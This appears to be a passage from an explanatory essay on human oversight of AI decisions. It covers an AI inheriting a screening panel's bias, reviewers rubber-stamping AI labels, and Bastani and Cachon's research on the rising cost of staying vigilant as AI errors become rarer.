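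An AI applies the same instructions to the five-hundredth entry as to the first, which is an advantage over a tired committee, but it can still copy the committee's bias. The examples in GPT-4's instructions came from Solve's screening decisions of the year before. De Freitas and colleagues warn that a system trained on past decisions can spread a panel's unspoken preferences to every later decision. A new member of a human panel might question those preferences, but in software they look like a neutral standard and affect every applicant in the same way.

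The harder problem for defenders of human authority is approval without scrutiny. Officials checking Consult's labels took about 20 seconds per answer, and a person who approves nearly everything that quickly may have formal authority but little real control. That person can also take the blame for a decision that the AI in effect made.

Better AI makes careful checking harder to sustain. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Bastani and Cachon's research on the cost of keeping people vigilant. Suppose checking one output properly takes £1 of someone's time. If the AI gets one output in 20 wrong, finding each mistake costs £20. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, finding each mistake costs £1,000. According to Bastani and Cachon, an organisation may then rationally delay using better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable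 system because it keeps people alert.

For routine decisions with small stakes, an organisation may be more honest if it relies on the AI entirely than if it pretends that someone is checking. Relying entirely on the AI is much less attractive when a single mistake could cost more than £1,000 or when the people affected haven't agreed to it. An organisation that keeps a human check in those cases needs to know whether the check works, and could find out by adding a few deliberate errors to the outputs and counting how many the checkers catch.
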